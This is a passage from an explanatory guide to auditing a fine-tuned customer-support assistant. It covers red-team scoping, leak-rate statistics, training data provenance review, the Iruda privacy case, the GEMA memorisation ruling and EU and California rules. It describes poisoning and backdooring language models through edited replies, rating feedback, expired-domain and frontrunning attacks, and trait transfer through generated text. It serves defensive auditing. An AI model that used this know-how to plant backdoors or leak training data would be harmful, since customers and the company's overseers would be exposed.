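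Before testing starts, devansh recommends written authorisation with names, signatures and dates, a list of what is out of scope, and a contact for critical findings that can't wait for the final report.

Testers need a separate copy of the assistant for any experiment that changes the model or its data, such as planting canaries or adding harmless poisoned tickets to see whether the company's screening catches them. The company must never release this copy to customers. Apart from these changes, the copy should match the real assistant. OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the production versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration, and sending attacks through the normal interface so that the filters also apply.

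A copy of a fine-tuned model may contain everything the original memorised. Kressel and colleagues observe that software usually moves from less protected development environments towards production, but sensitive information should not flow into less protected environments. A model tuned on real tickets therefore shouldn't run on an ordinary test server.

An extraction test is meant to turn up real people's details, so the rules also have to cover how testers handle those details. devansh would forbid testers from taking away user data, training data or weights beyond what the company authorises for a demonstration, and would require them to destroy all test data afterwards. But Schellman wants testers to show the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope. Testers can satisfy both by demonstrating the leak with one or two records and having software count the rest.

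A few details are easy to miss:

- The log should contain the ticket number and the type of detail, and leave out the detail itself. A hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a phone number isn't a safe substitute, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.
- Prompts that use the beginning of a ticket also contain customer data. The company should keep them for later tests, and the testers should delete their copies.
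- If the testers use a rented language model to judge the answers, its vendor receives any leaked details too.

### Rates in place of pass or fail

A conventional software test compares a result with a single correct answer. NVISO explains that a language model can give many acceptable answers to the same prompt, so the tester has to check whether they stay within agreed limits. Fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero makes a run easier to repeat, but the model may still break those limits under other conditions.

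OWASP AI Exchange recommends running each test several times. For agents, it advises reporting how often a finding recurs instead of a single pass or fail, and the same makes sense for leaks. If the assistant outputs a certain customer's address in 3 of 500 attempts, the report should give the rate as 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%. If that is the true rate, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting the address at least once. The Exchange rightly warns against dismissing a serious outcome just because it is rare.

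The same calculation shows how large a retest has to be. If the company tries to fix the leak and the tester then sees no address in 100 attempts, the fix may have done nothing, because an unchanged model would produce that result $0.994^{100} \approx 55\%$ of the time. With 500 attempts, the figure falls to 5%.

The company still has to decide whether to release the assistant. Under the Exchange's method, a test fails if the company can't accept the harm given how likely it is. Setting a limit before testing, such as revealing no customer's full address in 3,000 attempts, prevents anyone from relaxing it after seeing the results.

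The report also has to name what the testers left out. For agents and document retrieval, the Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings in their own right. Applied to an assessment of the router assistant without access to the data, this could produce the following list:

- The testers did not examine the tickets, so altered replies may remain.
- They tried router names, dates and languages as triggers, but no other kinds.
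- They had no information about the base model's pretraining data.
- The company added 1,200 tickets after the test and tuned the model again.

The last gap will recur with every update. devansh criticises companies that test once before launch and then fine-tune every week. The router company could repeat its automated ticket checks and saved extraction prompts after each fine-tuning run, and commission a full assessment when it changes its base model or a data supplier.

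### Is deeper access worth the trouble?

Full access costs more, mainly because it takes more of skilled people's time. But having the data can make some questions much quicker to answer. Sorting the tickets by router and comparing the refund replies may take an afternoon, whereas finding the same problem by talking to the model depends on thinking of the right question. In Anthropic's blind audits, a search engine for the training data was one of the most useful tools. Training a control model takes one more fine-tuning run. The objection is strongest for low-risk tools, where the company could spend more on the assessment than any likely failure would cost.

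Exposing the data to the tester is a more serious problem. An assistant might reveal a few customers' addresses after thousands of attempts, but a stolen copy of the tickets would reveal all of them. The tester may not need a copy, though. They can write the searches, have the company run them on its own machines, and receive only ticket numbers and counts. If they need to read some tickets, they can do so under supervision on a company computer. This works badly if the company suspects one of its own staff, because that person might be running the searches. In that case, an outsider should have direct access to the data, but still on the company's premises.

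When a vendor holds the weights, the tester can't use any method that requires them. The vendor's audit report may help in assessing the security of its systems, but it won't show whether the company's tickets contain poison. The company can ask for more before it signs a contract, and OWASP suggests citing individual AISVS requirements when evaluating vendors. The company still has the tickets, so it can search them. If the vendor's terms allow, it can also test the tuned model with queries.

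## What does a review of training data sources examine?

A review of training data sources establishes where each record came from, who could have changed it and whether the company had the right to train on it. The router company's 20,000 tickets may have started as one export from its support system. By the time of training, the file could also contain replies that a contractor rewrote, examples from a public dataset, answers that customers rated and text that another model wrote. The reviewer first sorts the records by origin:

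| Source | Who could alter it | Sensitive content it may bring | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples written by contractors | The contractor's staff and subcontractors | Details copied from real tickets or another client's work | Edit log by person, contract, copy from before the edits |
| Public datasets | The uploader, later maintainers, owners of linked websites | Scraped personal data, copyrighted text | Exact version, hashes, licence, download date |
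| Customer records and chat logs | Customers, support agents, database administrators | Names, addresses, payment details | Privacy notice at the time of collection, deletion requests, access log |
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Whatever users typed | Number of examples per account, version history |
| Text generated by another model | Whoever controls that model, its prompt or the filtering of its output | Details from the prompt or from the model's own training data | Model version, prompt, settings, terms of use |
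| Base models and adapters | The publisher, and anyone who converted or re-uploaded the files | Text memorised in earlier training | Publisher's hashes or signature, list of components, supplier's assurances |

### Records from inside the company

The reviewer needs an edit log that links each change to a person, because an access log that shows the contractor opening and saving 6,000 tickets looks normal. The reviewer should also ask whether the contractor used a chatbot to write any replies. If so, those replies should be classed as generated text, and the company should know which model produced them.

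When a company fine-tunes a model on support tickets, customers can't edit the agents' replies, but the training file also includes the customers' own messages and any private details they typed. The reviewer should compare the file with the company's list of deletion requests. If the company exported the tickets in March and a customer asked for deletion in April, the support system may have removed the ticket while the training file still contains it.

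User feedback lets outsiders influence what the model learns. If the company turns ratings into preference pairs, a customer who clicks "helpful" on a bad reply marks it as the one to imitate. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) says that feedback needs the same security as other training data, and that the company should validate the model again each time it adds new feedback. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published this guidance jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. A reviewer can count the examples from each account. If a handful of accounts supplied 50 or more, they deserve a closer look, because that many can be enough to plant a simple behaviour.

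### Data and models from outside

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. When a domain on such a list expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content, an attack known as split-view poisoning. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. If the curator recorded a hash of each item, users can detect and discard replaced items.

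Hashes don't detect frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker edits a website just before somebody takes a scheduled copy of it. The bad text is in the copy from the start, so the copy matches its hash. The NSA and its partners cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These attacks matter most for web-scale collections. A company that adds 2,000 public examples to its tickets can store the text itself and have somebody read all of it.

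A model can pass on traits through generated text that looks harmless, so a reviewer needs to do more than read the text. The reviewer also needs to know which model wrote it and whether that model shares its starting weights with the company's base model, since such traits transfer most reliably when it does. The reviewer should also check whether the prompt contained real customer tickets. If it did, the generated replies may repeat customers' details, which someone relying on a label such as "synthetic" would miss.

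A base model or adapter may have passed through several organisations before it reached the company. OWASP lists merged adapters and model conversion services among the points where development passes from one organisation to another. Some model files can run harmful code when a program loads them, and a model also needs a tokenizer, configuration files and often its own program code. A check of the weights alone would miss a change to any of these.

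### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inventory | Which datasets the company believes it used | Whether the list is complete |
| Version history | What changed between saved versions | What happened before the first one |
| Checksum | The file matches the one that somebody fingerprinted | Who made the file, and whether it was clean |
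| Digital signature | The file is unchanged since the holder of a key signed it | Whether it was clean when they signed it |
| Machine-learning bill of materials | Which components the supplier declared | Whether the supplier left anything out |
| Access log | Which accounts opened or changed the data | Whether a permitted change was honest |
| Supplier contract | What the supplier promised | Whether it kept the promise |
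| Consent or licence record | What somebody agreed to | Whether they had the right to agree, and whether training stayed within the terms |
| Sample of the raw data | What is in the records that somebody read | What is in the rest |

A cryptographic checksum is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file $D$ of any size into a 256-bit value $H(D)$. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different value. The reviewer recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one. This detects tampering only if the attacker could not change the recorded value, because someone who can replace both the file and its hash can make them match.

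A digital signature makes that replacement harder. The signer uses a private key to sign $H(D)$, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to this exact file. But if the contractor alters 90 replies in April and the company's data manager signs the finished file in May, the signature will still be valid in December, with the poisoned replies still in the file. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person sign their own revisions. This would tie the 90 changes to the contractor's key, though a person would still have to notice that they were bad.

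They also recommend an append-only record of every change. In one common design, each entry's hash includes the hash of the previous entry:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{change}_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the two are joined together. Altering entry 40 changes its hash and every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole record could recalculate all of them, so somebody outside that team should keep a copy of the latest hash. Under the agencies' guidance, the company checks the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database.

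A machine-learning bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software. OWASP recommends using one to track where data came from and how it changed. The list is most useful if a public dataset later turns out to be poisoned, because the company can find every model that used it.

RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide to safeguards, cites a software company's observation that provenance tracking usually begins when data enters an organisation's systems. This is often too late, because it misses the earlier history of a purchased dataset. Any records of that history will be with the seller, so the contract should give the buyer access to them.

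### How records make sampling cheaper

Documents alone can't reveal a bad reply, so the reviewer also has to read some tickets. If a share $q$ of a group is bad, the number of randomly chosen replies that gives a 95% chance of including at least one bad reply is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - q)}.$$

Suppose 90 of the 6,000 replies that the contractor edited now discourage refunds, and 300 of the edited replies concern refunds at all:

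| Group that the reviewer samples | Bad share | Replies to read |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 tickets | 0.45% | About 660 |
| The 6,000 edited replies | 1.5% | About 200 |
| The 300 edited refund replies | 30% | 9 |

An edit log cuts the reading by more than two-thirds, and sorting by subject cuts it to a few minutes. A reviewer who finds a discouraging reply should read all 300 replies, which takes about five hours at a minute each, and compare each with its version from before the edits.

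### What auditors and agencies recommend

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released on 22 June 2026, explains how auditors can test whether a model inventory is complete. They collect a list of models, which must include fine-tuned ones, from the company's registries and experiment records, then compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. They also check that each model in a sample from the list has the required documents and tests.

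The same method works for datasets. If a training log shows that a run read a file of customer ratings and the inventory doesn't include that file, the reviewer has found a missing source. Checking the logs is a better test than asking staff for a list, because people forget small files and a dishonest employee would leave them out.

The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to review dataset licences, contracts with outside data providers and the terms that govern a model's outputs, and to assess how the company tracks consent. Auditors should confirm that the company signs its weights and checkpoints and validates them before deployment. When an audit finds a problem, they check that the company fixed it in the right place, for example by retraining the model, cleaning the data or restricting access, and then retested the model.

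The agencies' guidance is more technical and more useful for spotting tampering, but some of its advice doesn't fit fine-tuning well. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but a backdoor needs only a few. Extra clean data also made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

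The agencies also suggest that a slow decline in performance probably comes from changing input data, while an abrupt decline points to an attack. However, a backdoor may not reduce performance at all.

The advice on outside suppliers is sound but limited by its wording. It calls for developers of base models to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. An honest developer could sign this for a poisoned model if nobody had found the poison yet.

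### What leaked in the Scatter Lab case

Scatter Lab's reuse of private chats led to South Korea's first privacy penalty against an AI developer. The company built its chatbot, Iruda, from conversations on the messaging app KakaoTalk, which users of another of its services, Science of Love, had submitted to get dating advice. Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In January 2021, amid complaints about the bot's abusive language, Asia Economy's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* carried reports that bank account numbers and account holders' names had been exposed.

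The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, announced its decision on 28 April 2021. Park (2021), in *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a lawyer's analysis of the decision, sets out three separate uses of the messages:

| Use | Messages | What the regulator found |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | About 9.4 billion, from some 600,000 users | The company did not delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses |
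| Database of replies | About 100 million, from women in their twenties | Iruda selected one of these messages as its answer |
| Sample published on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 1,431 | The sample included 22 first names, 34 place names and people's relationships |

Iruda answered with other people's stored messages. The trained model selected each message but did not write it, so any personal detail in an answer came from the database. The training set was about 94 times as large as the database, but the findings Park reports include no figure for details leaking from the trained weights. The GitHub sample was a third route for exposure, because the company published those messages as text alongside its models. The case is good evidence of what can go wrong with chat logs, but not of a model reciting memorised text.

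(The accounts differ on the place names. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English summary, describes them as excluding districts and neighbourhoods. Park gives them as district and neighbourhood names, which would make people easier to identify, and a Korean press report agrees with him.)

Reviewers could have caught the problem before launch by reading the consent record. Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to a policy that mentioned "new service development". The regulator decided that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot built on their private messages. A reviewer therefore has to read what users saw and judge whether it describes the planned training, because a database field marked "consented" doesn't show what they were told.

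Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the company had kept personal information from people who had left its services, which it should have deleted by then. It had also collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. It was fined 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations.

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had already promised to discard both the database and the trained model once the investigations ended. Deleting only the database would have stopped the chatbot from returning stored replies, but anything the model had memorised would have remained in its weights. A class action followed, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a Seoul court's judgment of 12 June 2025 as under appeal.

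### When a model counts as personal data

In the EU, a model's weights can fall under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so a developer has an interest in calling its model anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across Europe, concluded in its December 2024 *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case.

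A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model or that queries could reveal it, even by accident. Regulators consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but sets no numerical threshold.

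This standard requires more than a low average leak rate. If the router company's assistant almost never reveals an address but regularly recites one customer's, the company can't call the model anonymous. A test that extracts no personal data only partly supports a claim of anonymity, since the EDPB treats it as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Regulators may expect less testing of an internal tool than of a public model.

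Under the opinion, regulators should also examine the developer's documentation of how it chose its sources, reduced personal data and tested the model, including who ran the tests and when. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, a regulator could find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

A company that uses another developer's model also has a duty to check where the training data came from. If personal data remains in the model, regulators should consider whether the company assessed how the developer obtained that data, and whether a court or regulator had already found an infringement. The EDPB expects a more detailed assessment where the planned use carries more risk. The router company should keep a dated record of this check for its base model.

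### Memorised lyrics in the Munich court

Copyright law raises a similar question about weights. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. As summarised in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them when asked simple questions. The court largely agreed on 11 November 2025.

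According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. This applied even though the models stored the lyrics as probability values, because people could retrieve them. The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the text and data mining exceptions, reasoning that they allow copying for analysis and that keeping the lyrics in a model does not serve that purpose.

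The ruling isn't final. The European Audiovisual Observatory stresses that it is a first-instance judgment about nine lyrics, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Munich's higher court. But the same regional court has since applied similar reasoning to music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI music company Suno must pay damages. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) explains that the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still holds a copy. It adds that this contradicts the English court's ruling in a case between Getty and Stability AI.

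Reviewers need to read licences closely, because a licence to copy material for analysis may not cover a model that memorises and recites it. For example, a router company that trains a model on a chip supplier's repair manuals should get written permission both to train on the manuals and to reproduce them in the model's output.

### Duties under the AI Act and California's AB 2013

The EU AI Act adds duties for providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 10, they must keep track of where their data came from and how they prepared it, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 adds rules on poisoning and confidentiality attacks. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring,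 so a company with a high-risk system should confirm the date in the current text.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, adopt a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on their models. The Commission can enforce these requirements from 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

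Fine-tuning rarely makes a company such a provider. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Three passes through the router company's 6 million tokens total 18 million tokens, about 1/600,000 of the 11 trillion in the pretraining estimate. For this company, Article 53 is mainly useful as a source of documents about the base model.

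California's AB 2013 could affect the router company more directly. Since 1 January 2026, developers that offer generative AI to the public in California have had to post a summary of their training data. The law counts companies that substantially modify a system as developers, and fine-tuning can qualify as substantial modification. The summary has to cover where the datasets came from, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. It also has to describe how the developer cleaned or modified the data, which here would include the contractor's 6,000 edits.
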